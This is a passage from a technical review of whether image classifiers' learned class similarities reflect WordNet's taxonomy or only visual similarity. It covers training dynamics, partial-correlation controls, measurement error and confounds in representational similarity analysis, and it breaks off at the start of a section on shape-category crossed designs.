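Six networks from three families, with between 8 and 101 layers, produced almost the same class structure, with correlations above 0.89. Huang and colleagues infer that the structure comes from the images and the task rather than from any particular network design. But the networks agree with one another far more than they agree with WordNet. If two networks correlated at 0.89 with each other and each at 0.56 with WordNet, they would still correlate at about 0.84 after controlling for WordNet. Most of the structure the networks share is therefore absent from WordNet.

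Perhaps the most surprising result is how early in training the agreement appears. Huang and colleagues retrained AlexNet from scratch for 50 epochs. After the first epoch, it classified only 8.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 51% at the end, but its correlation with WordNet had already reached 0.60. The relations between 19 broad groups, such as bird and device, stopped improving after that epoch, while the relations within groups, such as that between crane and flamingo, kept improving for about 40 epochs. Correlations between groups are not quite comparable with those within groups, because averaging over many classes removes noise and tends to raise a correlation. Still, a network with such low accuracy has learned little about individual classes, so its early agreement with WordNet must come from broad differences between large groups.

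### Confusions and other networks

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) studied confusion matrices, which count how often a network gives each wrong answer to images of each class. When they placed similar classes next to one another, more than 98% of the errors fell within two blocks, one of natural objects such as plants and animals and the other of artefacts. If the errors were random, only about half would fall within these blocks. Each block also contained smaller blocks, and ordering the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping. In AlexNet, the two main blocks were already visible after one epoch.

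They also trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of single layers. Early layers separated the broad groups nearly as well as the output layer did, but only deeper layers separated the narrow groups. This fits Huang and colleagues' observation that the division between living things and artefacts appears in lower layers and the finer structure only in higher ones.

The hierarchy in the errors does not seem to depend on deep learning. Deng, Berg and colleagues ran the experiments in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* (2010) two years before AlexNet. Alsallakh and colleagues cite that paper's conclusion that visual object categories are naturally hierarchical.

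Early studies of activations gave similar results. In *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2016) took activations from 27 layers of GoogLeNet and averaged them over 11 to 32 images per class, so that more than a million numbers represented each class. For each class, they ranked the other 999 by similarity and compared the ranking with WordNet's. The average rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.49 for all nine versions of WordNet distance they tried. On a two-dimensional map of the classes, a gap separated living things from the rest, although a few organisms with unusual shapes, such as the lobster and the dragonfly, fell on the wrong side.

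GoogLeNet's layers showed a slightly different pattern from AlexNet's. The correlation was 0.36 for the lowest layers, 0.46 for the middle ones and 0.41 for the top ones. This suggests that agreement with WordNet need not keep rising up to the output, although Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn against treating these values as definitive.

More recent networks show the same early rise. Filus and Żarski (2026), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, tracked six networks, including two vision transformers, over 400 epochs of training on 100 ImageNet classes. They measured the similarity of two classes by comparing their weights in the last layer. Alignment with WordNet rose steeply for about 25 epochs, then fell slightly and levelled off, while accuracy kept improving for 50 to 100 epochs. After five epochs, a ResNet's table of class similarities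 already had clear blocks for animals and artefacts, while the blocks for SwinV2, a transformer, were still faint. By epoch 200 the two networks' tables looked almost the same. The networks' wrong answers also moved closer in WordNet to the right ones during the early epochs. The alignment score is a cosine between two tables of positive numbers, which can be high even when the tables are unrelated. Its changes over training are informative, but its level can't be compared with Huang and colleagues' correlations.

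The case for emergence is strong if "emergence" means that networks come to resemble WordNet without being trained on it, but the resemblance is partial. Alsallakh and colleagues added branches to AlexNet that had to sort images into broad groups during training, starting with three groups at the first layer. The share of images for which the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. They credit the hierarchy. If they are right, the original AlexNet had not learned everything useful in it. But the branches also give the early layers a more direct training signal, and only a comparison with branches trained on arbitrary groups could show how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy.

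### Training on objects without their backgrounds

Shared settings, rather than the objects' kind or appearance, could also explain the match. Huang and colleagues tested this by retraining AlexNet on single objects. They took 544,546 training images in which boxes mark the objects, kept one box per image, chosen at random if there were several, and painted everything outside it white. The new network's class structure correlated at 0.83 with the original's, and its match with WordNet developed similarly during training. It classified 46.7% of test images correctly, slightly fewer than the network trained on whole photographs. Huang and colleagues conclude that objects appearing together is not critical to the structure.

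That conclusion seems right for most, but not all, of the structure. The boxes are rectangles, so a box around a shark still contains water. A correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31% of the variation unexplained, and replacing AlexNet with a much deeper network changed the class structure less than using the boxes did. Some of the difference may come from training on fewer than half as many images. The result fits Bersch and colleagues' finding, in their tests with erased and pasted objects, that networks use the surroundings but rely mainly on the object.

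The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that backgrounds explain most of the match. It can't separate the effects of semantic relatedness from those of visual similarity, because an object cut out of its background keeps both its category and its appearance.

### Why the relations must come from the images

A one-hot label for "dog" is as far from the label for "cat" as it is from the label for "truck", so the labels alone cannot lead a network to put dogs nearer to cats than to trucks. A network that does so must be responding to the photographs, which reflect the choices ImageNet's builders made about which classes and pictures to collect.

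Training on the labels even works against a taxonomy, because it rewards a network for keeping every class apart from every other. On its own, it favours equal distances between all classes. Filus and Żarski saw signs of this in their networks, where the most similar classes became more similar during the early epochs but then moved apart again, and the average similarity between classes moved towards zero. They suggest that networks separate similar classes to avoid confusing them, which would explain why alignment with WordNet slips after its peak. They also mention that networks may learn relations that WordNet similarity doesn't capture, such as one thing containing another.

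Even after thorough training on labels, a network's representations still reflect structure in the images. In a well-trained network, the last-layer representations of all the training images in a class nearly collapse onto one another. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, examined the small variation that remains. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs and trained a network on the five resulting labels. Although these labels gave the network no reason to distinguish the two classes in a pair, Yang and colleagues could reconstruct the original ten classes by grouping the representations by similarity, without using any labels.

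### A worked example with four classes

A small model shows how a division between animals and vehicles can arise from labels that mention neither. Suppose that a picture has only three visible features, and that the average pictures of four equally common classes have these values:

| Class | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Car | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
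| Truck | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Feature 1 might run from fur (1) to painted metal (−1). Feature 2 could be the length of the muzzle, which separates dogs from cats, and feature 3 some property of the bodywork that separates cars from trucks. The model is a linear network, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. What it can learn about the classes depends on how strongly each feature is associated with each label. For one-hot labels, these associations are the average feature values for each class, up to a constant factor.

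Singular value decomposition splits such a table into independent patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast between classes with the combination of features on which they differ, and its singular value measures its strength. The three columns in this table are perpendicular, so each column is its own pattern, and its singular value is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For feature 1 that is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2. For features 2 and 3 it is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. The strongest pattern is therefore feature 1, which separates the dog and the cat from the car and the truck.

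If the cat and the truck swap their values for feature 1, as if every photograph showed cats with metal surfaces and trucks with fur, the cat becomes (−1, −0.5, 0) and the truck becomes (1, 0, −0.5). The labels and the classes' places in WordNet stay the same. The largest singular value is now 2.12, and its pattern separates the dog and the truck from the cat and the car. The next singular value is 0.71, and its pattern groups the dog with the car and the cat with the truck. Neither pattern separates animals from vehicles, and the third singular value is 0.

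In both versions, the network's broadest division follows the strongest visible contrast. In the original version, this division agrees with WordNet only because fur and metal happen to coincide with animals and vehicles. Comparing that network with WordNet would show excellent agreement, although the network's only information about kinds came from the features.

### Why broad distinctions come first

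The same decomposition offers an explanation for AlexNet's early agreement with WordNet. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed linear networks with two layers of weights, which start out very small. They found that the strength *a* of each pattern grows over time along an S-shaped curve:

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/*τ*) / (e^(2*st*/*τ*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

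A pattern takes about (*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀) to learn, where *s* is its singular value, *a*₀ is its strength at the start, and *τ* is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Stronger patterns are therefore learned first. If *a*₀ is 0.01, the division with singular value 2 takes about 2.6*τ*, and the two with singular value 0.71 take about 6.0*τ*. Between those times, the network can tell animals from vehicles but not dogs from cats. AlexNet after its first epoch, with a correlation of 0.60 and an accuracy of 8.9%, looks much like a network at this stage.

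This sequence depends on the network's depth. With only one layer of weights, the learning time is *τ* ln(*s*/*a*₀), which varies only weakly with the singular value *s*, so the network learns all the patterns at roughly the same time.

The formula doesn't explain why broad distinctions should have the larger singular values. Saxe and colleagues explain this with a model of evolution in which features pass down a branching tree, with a small chance of changing on each branch, and the items are the tips. Items with a recent common ancestor then share more features, and the broadest splits have the largest singular values. The model idealises the common descent that makes related animals look alike. It fits artefacts less well, because they don't inherit their features down a single tree.

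Their model takes an item's identity, such as "canary", and returns its properties, such as being able to fly, whereas a classifier takes visible features and returns a name. Swapping inputs and outputs swaps the rows and columns of the table but leaves the singular values unchanged, so the ranking of the patterns stays the same. The formula also assumes that inputs are nearly uncorrelated, which is reasonable when each input merely identifies an item. This assumption is harder to apply to photographs, whose features are strongly correlated, since fur, eyes and muzzles tend to appear together.

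A more basic limitation is that the linear model starts with useful features. No single pixel stands for fur, and a dog's appearance in a photograph varies with the direction it faces, its distance and the lighting. A real network has to construct a detector for fur, which takes nonlinear steps that this theory leaves out. The model explains how visible features can produce something like a taxonomy once a network has them, but it can't predict which features a particular network will find.

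The choice of classes also affects the result. A feature's sum of squares grows with the number of classes that share it, so a feature common to 120 dog breeds forms a strong pattern even if it distinguishes no other animals. Since the classes come from WordNet, the taxonomy can indirectly affect the class structure.

### What "through the images" can include

If relations between classes come from the images, they should also appear in networks trained without any labels. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared eight supervised networks with CLIP and with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. For each network, they joined 100 ImageNet classes by their strongest similarities into a tree, with just enough links to connect every class. They then recorded the depth in WordNet of the nearest common ancestor of each linked pair, counting the root as level 1.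 The average depth was between 7.1 and 7.6 for the supervised networks, 7.7 for DINOv2 and 7.8 for CLIP. Trees built from WordNet similarities reached about 8.5.

Filus and colleagues call the result for DINOv2 surprising because its training doesn't require it to learn categories. The result supports the view that images alone are enough to produce the class structure. They also describe levels 7 to 9 as specific, but these levels seem general, since on the path to "golden retriever" they are "animal", "chordate" and "vertebrate". An average can also hide a mix of very close and unrelated pairs. Two hunting dogs share an ancestor at level 15 or deeper, while a retriever and a garbage truck share one at level 4.

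Images can also convey relations that have nothing to do with how objects look. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on written words. They drew each word on 96 photographs and subtracted the network's response to the same photographs with scrambled lettering from its response to those with the word intact. They used the average difference as the network's representation of the word. They then checked which words had similar representations, controlling for similar spelling.

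In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of 60 country names had their capital's name among their ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,560 candidates. The rate was under 2% for an untrained network, and the DINOv2 models did no better. Success rates for synonyms were much lower, at 6% and 10%. The written names "Germany" and "Berlin" don't look alike, and countries don't resemble cities. The models presumably learned the connection from pictures, such as maps or signs, in which the two names appear together or near similar things.

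Learning from text inside images probably contributes little to the class structure of AlexNet or other networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, since even DINOv2 showed almost none of it. The one-hot argument establishes that relations between classes enter through the images, but those images can include text. If the largest current models have seen enough captions, labels and signs in their pictures, they may learn from them that two things are related even when they look nothing alike.

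### Which visual features, and what training adds

The argument from the labels also doesn't establish which level of visual similarity accounts for the structure. The low correlations in AlexNet's first two layers suggest that edges and simple colours account for only a little of it. Alsallakh and colleagues found that units in GoogLeNet that respond to a whole group of classes mostly detect shape, pose or background. Combinations of shape and pose distinguished birds, mammals and insects, and backgrounds helped to identify fishes and geological formations. Units that detect colour and some textures tended to respond to classes scattered across the hierarchy.

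Some of these group features did not depend on the kind of thing pictured. Certain units responded strongly to both wheeled vehicles and mammals because they detected a pose that the two share in photographs. Alsallakh and colleagues found no unit that clearly distinguished devices as a group. This suggests that the network does not represent "device" as a kind, though the category could also be spread across many units that don't stand out individually.

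Networks also place some classes close together that WordNet keeps far apart. In an EfficientNet, one of the supervised networks that Filus and colleagues tested, coral reef was close to both the rock beauty, a reef fish, and the bolete, a mushroom. They attribute the first link to the fish's habitat and the second to the mushroom's looks, since boletes grow in clusters that resemble coral. Another network linked toucans with green mambas, which may share green markings and a leafy background, and robins with stages, where instruments can look like branches. These explanations are interpretations of a few example images and not tests. But a network that grouped classes by appearance and setting would form links like these, and they are hard to explain if it grouped classes by kind.

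It is equally unclear whether training adds anything to the similarities already present in the pixels. The labels do specify which photographs belong together, so a network has to discount pose, lighting and background to give the same answer for a husky running on snow and a husky asleep on a sofa. Once it does, its representations can reflect the resemblance between huskies and wolves, which the raw pixels obscure. The rise in correlation from AlexNet's first layer to its fifth would then mean only that later layers represent visual similarity better. Class labels are apparently not essential for this, since DINOv2 reaches a similar depth in WordNet without them.

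Alternatively, later layers may bring semantically related classes closer together than their visible features warrant. One-hot labels don't reward this, but it could still happen. A partial correlation that controls for visual similarity at the level of parts and complex features would help test it. Some of the match with WordNet should remain if later layers have this effect, and it should disappear if they only capture visual similarity better.

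## Can statistics separate the two on ordinary images?

Visual and semantic similarity are imperfectly correlated, so researchers can test whether a network's class structure still follows WordNet after controlling for how alike the classes look. They usually use partial correlation and variance partitioning, and the result depends heavily on how they measure visual similarity. If the measure misses visible features that related classes share, the remaining agreement with WordNet will look semantic when it isn't. Controlling for a measure that already contains category information will remove a real semantic contribution.

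### Partial correlation and variance partitioning

The calculation needs three dissimilarity matrices for the same classes: the network's, WordNet's and one for visual similarity. Suppose a researcher predicts the network's distances from the visual distances with a straight line, does the same for the WordNet distances, and keeps only the errors of both predictions. A positive error in the network's matrix means that the network places two classes farther apart than their looks would predict. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It follows directly from three ordinary correlations:

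partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

Here *a* is the correlation between the network and WordNet, *b* is that between the network and visual similarity, and *c* is that between WordNet and visual similarity. For AlexNet's last layer, Huang and colleagues found *a* = 0.56. They didn't measure *b* or *c*, so this example uses invented values of *b* = 0.60 and *c* = 0.50. The numerator is 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26 and the denominator is √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.69, so the partial correlation is about 0.38. With these values, WordNet seems to explain some of AlexNet's class structure that visual similarity does not.

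Variance partitioning uses the same three correlations but expresses the result as shares of the variation in the network's distances. A regression on WordNet and visual similarity together explains a share *R*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²), which is 0.45 in this example. Visual similarity alone explains *b*², or 0.36, so adding WordNet explains another 0.09.

| Part of the variation | Calculation | Share in the invented example |
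|---|---|---|
| Explained only by WordNet | *R*² − *b*² | 9% |
| Explained only by visual similarity | *R*² − *a*² | 14% |
| Explained by either | *a*² + *b*² − *R*² | 22% |
| Explained by neither | 1 − *R*² | 55% |

The 22% that either measure could explain is the confound, and it makes up half of everything the two measures explain. A regression can't determine how much of it is due to visual similarity and how much to semantic relatedness. All of it is due to visual similarity if the network groups classes only by appearance, but some may be due to semantic relatedness if the network also responds to that.

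Both methods also assume linear relations. If a network's distances level off for classes that look very different, a linear fit leaves systematic errors that WordNet distances may happen to match. Using ranks instead of raw distances reduces this problem.

### How measurement error imitates meaning

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is signal and not noise. Noise in the visual measure weakens its correlations with everything else, so controlling for it removes too little of the effect of looks. If the noise is random and the reliability is *q*, dividing *b* and *c* by √*q* estimates the correlations that a noiseless measure would have. The partial correlation becomes:

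corrected partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*/*q*) / √((1 − *b*²/*q*)(1 − *c*²/*q*))

With an invented reliability of 0.5, *b* rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and *c* from 0.50 to 0.71. The partial correlation falls from 0.38 to about −0.11, so measurement error alone could have produced all of the apparent semantic remainder. The corrected partial correlation is 0.34 at a reliability of 0.9, 0.24 at 0.7, and zero at about 0.54. The negative sign means little because the correction is unstable in this range. Lowering the uncorrected *b* from 0.60 to 0.55 changes the result from −0.11 to 0.02.

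A reliability of 0.5 is plausible. Brust and Denzler's five visual measures correlated with one another at only 0.17 on average. If all five were equally noisy measures of a single quantity, their average would have a reliability of (5 × 0.17) / (1 + 4 × 0.17), or 0.51. This estimate is rough because pixel comparisons and classifier confusions capture partly different aspects of appearance.

Researchers can estimate the noise in the visual matrix by computing it twice, from different photographs of the same classes, and correlating the results, but few do anything similar. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) points out that brain imaging researchers typically don't estimate the diagonal of a dissimilarity matrix, which should show how reproducible each item's pattern is. Without it, they can't measure how reliable the matrix is as a whole.

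Even a perfectly reproducible measure can be a poor control. GIST, a hand-designed summary of edges and layout, would give nearly the same matrix from any two large samples of photographs, but it would miss features such as eyes and wheels. This omission is worse than random noise because semantically related classes tend to share the features that GIST misses.

The variance inflation factor, the usual check on a regression with correlated predictors, does not detect the problem either. It measures how much overlap between predictors increases the uncertainty of their estimated effects. Turini and Võ (2022), in *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, computed these factors and treated values below 5 as safe. In the invented example the factor is 1/(1 − 0.5²), or 1.33, although the semantic remainder could be entirely false.

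### Which visual measure to control for

Pixel and GIST comparisons control for too little of the visual similarity between classes, and much of what they miss counts toward WordNet's partial correlation. The obvious remedy is to control for richer features from a trained network, and psychologists often choose AlexNet.

Becker and Cabeza (2022), in *Assessing creativity independently of language*, designed puzzles in which people find an object that connects two pictures. For a corset and a stopwatch, the answer is an hourglass, which has the corset's shape and the stopwatch's function. To confirm that the pictures worked as intended, they measured visual similarity with AlexNet's penultimate layer. The answers correlated at 0.61 on average with the objects chosen to look like them and at 0.53 with those chosen to share their meaning. The difference was in the expected direction but small,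 given that the second set of objects was picked to look different from the answers. The layer may respond to shared category as well as appearance. Plain white backgrounds could also have raised both figures.

Turini and Võ likewise used an early and a late layer of AlexNet to represent simple and complex visual features. Heinen, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Task-relevant representational spaces in human memory traces*, label AlexNet's last three layers "higher-order perceptual". They asked 102 people to compare photographs of animals either on perceptual qualities or on conceptual ones, such as how approachable an animal is. The last layer matched the conceptual ratings slightly better than the perceptual ones, with average correlations of 0.13 and 0.10. The average of the three layers also predicted the conceptual ratings better than the language model that Heinen and colleagues used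 to represent meaning.

Huang and colleagues treat the last layer of the same network as evidence of semantic relatedness. If that layer measures visual similarity, their correlation of 0.56 is largely between visual similarity and WordNet. If it measures semantic relatedness, psychologists who control for AlexNet's later layers are removing some semantic relatedness along with the visual similarity. Correlations with these layers can't show which description is right.

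The circularity has a large effect when the system under study is a classifier. Suppose a researcher studying AlexNet uses a second network as the visual control. This network correlates with AlexNet at 0.89, about the lowest value that Huang and colleagues found between networks, and with WordNet at 0.56. Controlling for it would reduce AlexNet's correlation with WordNet from 0.56 to 0.16. The reduction would be the same whether the two networks shared visual information or concepts.

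Using a network trained without labels, such as DINOv2, keeps the labels out of the control. But the network may still have learned about kinds of things from the images, and its strongest links between classes follow WordNet about as closely as those of supervised networks. Controlling for it would show what labels add to training on images alone, a narrower question than whether a class structure is visual or semantic.

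### Why pairs of classes are not independent observations

A correlation of 0.003 would be statistically significant in a standard test that treats each of the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes as a separate observation. But each class appears in 999 of those pairs. If the photographs of one class are unusual, perhaps because most show the object on a plain background, all 999 of its distances shift together. The matrix therefore contains far less independent information than 499,500 separate observations would.

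Representational similarity analysis deals with this by shuffling class names rather than individual distances. Each shuffle moves whole rows and columns of the distance matrix together, so the matrix keeps its internal structure, including any class that is far from all the others. The shuffle breaks only the link between names and positions.

Four classes are enough to show the difference. Suppose a network puts the dog with the wolf and the car with the truck, as a taxonomy does, so that the two agree on all six pairs. There are only three ways to divide four classes into two pairs, so shuffling the class names produces a perfect match a third of the time. Perfect agreement on four classes is therefore weak evidence even that the match isn't chance. Shuffling the six distances independently would produce a perfect match only once in 15 shuffles, because the two short distances could then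 fall in 15 different places.

Shuffling the class names in the WordNet matrix can distort a test of the partial correlation, because it also destroys the matrix's correlation with visual similarity. The real result is then compared with results from data in which looks and meaning are unrelated. One solution is to subtract the distances that visual similarity predicts from the network's distances, shuffle the class names on the residuals, and add the predictions back before recomputing the partial correlation. This is a fair test of whether chance could explain the partial correlation. But if the measure of visual similarity is incomplete, the similarity it misses can produce a spurious partial correlation that easily passes the test.

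### Named features and named categories

Verbal descriptions of an object's visible features provide a visual measure that doesn't come from a classifier. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, used such descriptions to explain human judgements of similarity. Sixteen people arranged 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and artefacts on a screen, with similar objects close together. They weren't told which properties to use, but 15 reported sorting by category, and most used shape and colour within categories.

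Another 15 people listed visible features of the same pictures, such as "eye", "red" or "curved", and categories, such as "face" or "animal". A further 14 judged which labels applied to each picture. After merging labels that nearly always went together, Jozwik and colleagues had 120 visual dimensions and 114 categorical ones. Each dimension gives a matrix, with 0 for pairs of pictures that both have or both lack the property and 1 for pairs that differ. They weighted these matrices to fit the human judgements for 84 of the pictures and tested the predictions on the other eight. They repeated this until they had covered every pair. They fitted the layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 in the same way.

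The last layer of AlexNet predicted the judgements better than any model built from visible features. The last layer of VGG-16 beat all of those models except the one that combined every feature. Categories, except the narrowest ones such as "great dane", outperformed every layer of both networks.

Jozwik and colleagues made a comparison that works much like variance partitioning, though they did not compute partial correlations. Adding the categories to a network's last layer improved predictions of human judgements, but adding the last layer to the categories did not. The last layer therefore explained nothing detectable in the judgements beyond what the categories already explained. This doesn't show that the layer is categorical, because features that separate the categories well would give the same result.

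Jozwik and colleagues also compared the networks directly with the two sets of labels. The convolutional layers, which come earlier in each network, correlated more strongly with the visible features, and the fully connected layers at the end correlated more strongly with the categories. But the researchers had already reweighted the layers to fit human judgements, which were strongly categorical. That reweighting favours units that separate the categories, so it could have exaggerated the shift from features to categories across the layers.

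Named features also explain more of the broad structure than this comparison might suggest. In their 2016 analysis of the judgements, Jozwik and colleagues found that visible features predicted the division between animate and inanimate things and the tight clusters of human and animal faces. Only categories predicted the finer arrangement into humans, other animals, natural objects and artefacts. A list of visible features can thus reproduce the broadest division in most networks' class structure, the one between animate and inanimate things.

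A list of words is an incomplete measure of appearance, since "curved" covers many different outlines. People may also write "eye" partly because they have recognised an animal. Deep-network features are also incomplete. Jozwik (2023) reports that object parts and basic categories explained some activity in higher visual cortex that deep networks did not. Controlling for deep-network features could therefore remove some category information and still miss some of the visible parts.

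### Separate models for images, text and both

Shoham, Grosbard and colleagues (2024), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Visual and Semantic Information*, used three trained models to measure similarity between items. The items were 20 famous faces and 20 objects. VGG-16 provided the visual measure, and SGPT, a language model, provided the semantic measure from Wikipedia text about each item. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, represented a mixture of the two. Participants rated how alike two items looked, either while viewing the pictures or from memory, given only the names.

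To reduce the confound, Shoham and colleagues selected the 20 objects for which VGG-16 and SGPT agreed least, which brought the correlation between the two models down to 0.17. For the faces it was 0.09. Low overlap makes the controls much safer. In the invented AlexNet example, if *c* were 0.17 instead of 0.50, a visual reliability of 0.5 would no longer cast doubt on the semantic remainder, because correcting for it would raise the partial correlation from 0.58 to 0.69. However, because the objects were selected this way, the results don't describe typical objects.

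The table gives the partial correlation between each model and people's ratings, controlling for the other two models. The values are averaged over participants after a transformation that changes correlations of this size only slightly.

| Model | Faces, viewed | Faces, from memory | Objects, viewed | Objects, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (images) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
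| SGPT (text) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

All of these except the 0.07 were statistically significant. The text model contributed more when people worked from memory, and the image model contributed more when they could see the pictures. In a regression on the averaged ratings of viewed objects, VGG-16 explained 38% of the variation, adding CLIP raised this to 43%, and adding SGPT raised it to 53%. For remembered objects, the figures were 22%, 35% and 68%. The increases depend on the order in which the models enter, because the first model is credited with all the variation it shares with later ones, so the 5 points for CLIP on viewed objects are only what it adds to VGG-16.

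The 0.24 for SGPT and viewed objects affects the choice of a visual control. Participants looked at the pictures and judged only appearance, yet SGPT, which was trained without images, explained part of their ratings that neither VGG-16 nor CLIP did. If meaning influences how alike people think things look, human ratings of visual similarity are not a purely visual measure either. But the Wikipedia text may instead describe shapes and parts that the two image-trained models represent poorly, in which case the part of the ratings that only SGPT explained would be visual.

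An experiment with unfamiliar faces shows why such remainders are hard to interpret. Shoham and colleagues repeated the viewing task with 20 faces that neither the participants nor the networks knew. CLIP's partial correlation with the ratings was still 0.21 after they controlled for VGG-16, and VGG-16's was 0.09 after they controlled for CLIP. Knowledge about the people can't explain these correlations. Shoham and colleagues suggest that learning about familiar faces shapes the visual features that people and CLIP use for all faces. CLIP might also have better visual features because it differs from VGG-16 in design and training data as well as in its use of captions. An image-text model's advantage over an image model is therefore not in itself evidence of meaning.

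The significance tests have limits too. Shoham and colleagues tested the correlations between models as if the 190 pairs were independent, though they come from only 20 items. By that test, even the correlation of 0.17 between VGG-16 and SGPT was significant. With 20 independent observations, a correlation would have to be about 0.44 to be significant. The tests of the partial correlations treat each participant as one observation, so they support generalising to other people but not to other objects.

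### Different features, same distances

The controls so far assume that the researcher knows which visual features to measure. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* how much an unknown feature can distort the comparison. In their example, one system responds only to how shiny objects are and another only to their overall shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems produce similar distances between the objects from entirely different information.

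To test this on real networks, Dujmović and colleagues first trained a VGG-16 normally on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then added a single pixel to each training image, in a position that depended on the class, and trained more copies of the network on the altered images. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the distances between classes in the normal network. The copies learned to rely on the pixel alone, classifying altered test images perfectly but performing near chance without the pixel.

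On altered images, the pixel-reading network matched the normal one about as well as two normally trained networks match each other. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances. The same method worked with recordings from macaque visual cortex, using a small white patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as well as one trained on real images did.

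To address the possible objection that such convenient pixels don't occur in real photographs, Dujmović and colleagues used a dataset of six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects. They placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, not the brain data, with all the animate categories near one another and faces nearer to faces than to bodies. The resulting network again matched human brain responses as well as a normally trained one, while random placement gave a weaker match. Any feature whose distances follow the hierarchy could have this effect. Real photographs may contain several such features, since dogs and cats are closer to each other than to ships in shape, colour and texture.

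By the same reasoning, a network that read only pixels placed according to WordNet distance would agree well with WordNet, though it would have learned neither concepts nor anything people would call appearance. This agreement would look semantic because it would remain after a partial correlation controlled for texture, outline and parts. To remove it, a researcher would have to think of measuring the pixels.

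These experiments seem to have no published reply, but Dujmović and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosophy of mind. On a holistic view, a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same distances between their representations represent the world in the same way, whatever features they use. Dujmović and colleagues respond that these distances depend on the test images. The pixel-reading network matched the normal one on altered photographs but stopped matching it once the pixel was gone.

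Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments show that such confounds can occur, not that they explain any particular published result. They also consider the method useful when one of the two matrices represents a clear hypothesis. A WordNet matrix comes closer to this than a matrix from a brain or a second network, because its distances have a known source. But the hierarchical pixels show that knowing the source of one matrix's distances doesn't reveal which features produced the distances in the other.

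More recent papers add reasons for caution. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) adds symmetries among the test images to the possible confounds. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, standard measures of alignment can't distinguish networks that share internal circuits from networks that only produce the same overall outputs.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how much of a current vision model's agreement with WordNet remains after controlling for visual similarity at several levels. A weak control such as GIST and a strong one such as DINOv2 would give a rough range for the semantic remainder, provided that the study also reported the reliability of each. The study would also need to control for objects appearing in the same settings. Turini and Võ, for example, counted how often objects occur together in annotated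 photographs and used the counts as a separate predictor of human judgements. But no set of controls can include a feature that nobody has thought to measure. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* that researchers will have to change the images themselves so that the confounded features are no longer correlated.

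## Do networks represent category when shape is made independent of it?

If researchers choose images so that an object's overall shape gives no clue to its category, a network that groups objects only by overall shape will no longer seem to group them by category. With such images, the last layers of image classifiers from 2012 to 2015 still place objects of the same category closer together than expected by chance, but the effect is modest, and finer visual details could account for it.

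### How crossing separates shape from category

A crossed design contains every combination of two properties. Here, every category includes an object of every shape type, so knowing that an object is long and thin doesn't help predict whether it is an animal or a tool. This removes the link between shape and category from the images themselves, whereas a partial correlation adjusts for shape afterward.

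Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Dissociations and Associations between Shape and Category Representations*, built an image set that makes shape independent of category for a brain imaging experiment. It has 54 greyscale photographs, nine from each of six categories: minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools. Each of the nine objects in a category has a different shape type, and each shape type includes one object from every category. One shape type includes an owl and a bunch of grapes.

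The 54 images form 1,431 pairs, of which 216 share a category, 135 share a shape type, and 1,080 share neither. Suppose one network puts two images at distance 0 if they share a shape type and at distance 1 if they don't, and another does the same for category. Their dissimilarity matrices correlate at −0.14, slightly below zero because no pair shares both category and shape type. As long as the shape matching is exact, a network that sorts purely by shape can't produce a positive correlation with category. In the opening example of the dog, wolf, car and truck, by contrast, the matrices for looks and kind were identical.

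Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, crossed fewer properties and used more images of each combination. Their 32 greyscale photographs show eight each of pets, insects, tools and vegetables. The pets and vegetables have compact, "blob-like" shapes, and the insects and tools have elongated, "bar-like" ones. The blobs include a guinea pig and a squash, and the bars include a slug and a wooden spoon. Category here means only whether something is an animal.

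### Checking that shape doesn't predict category

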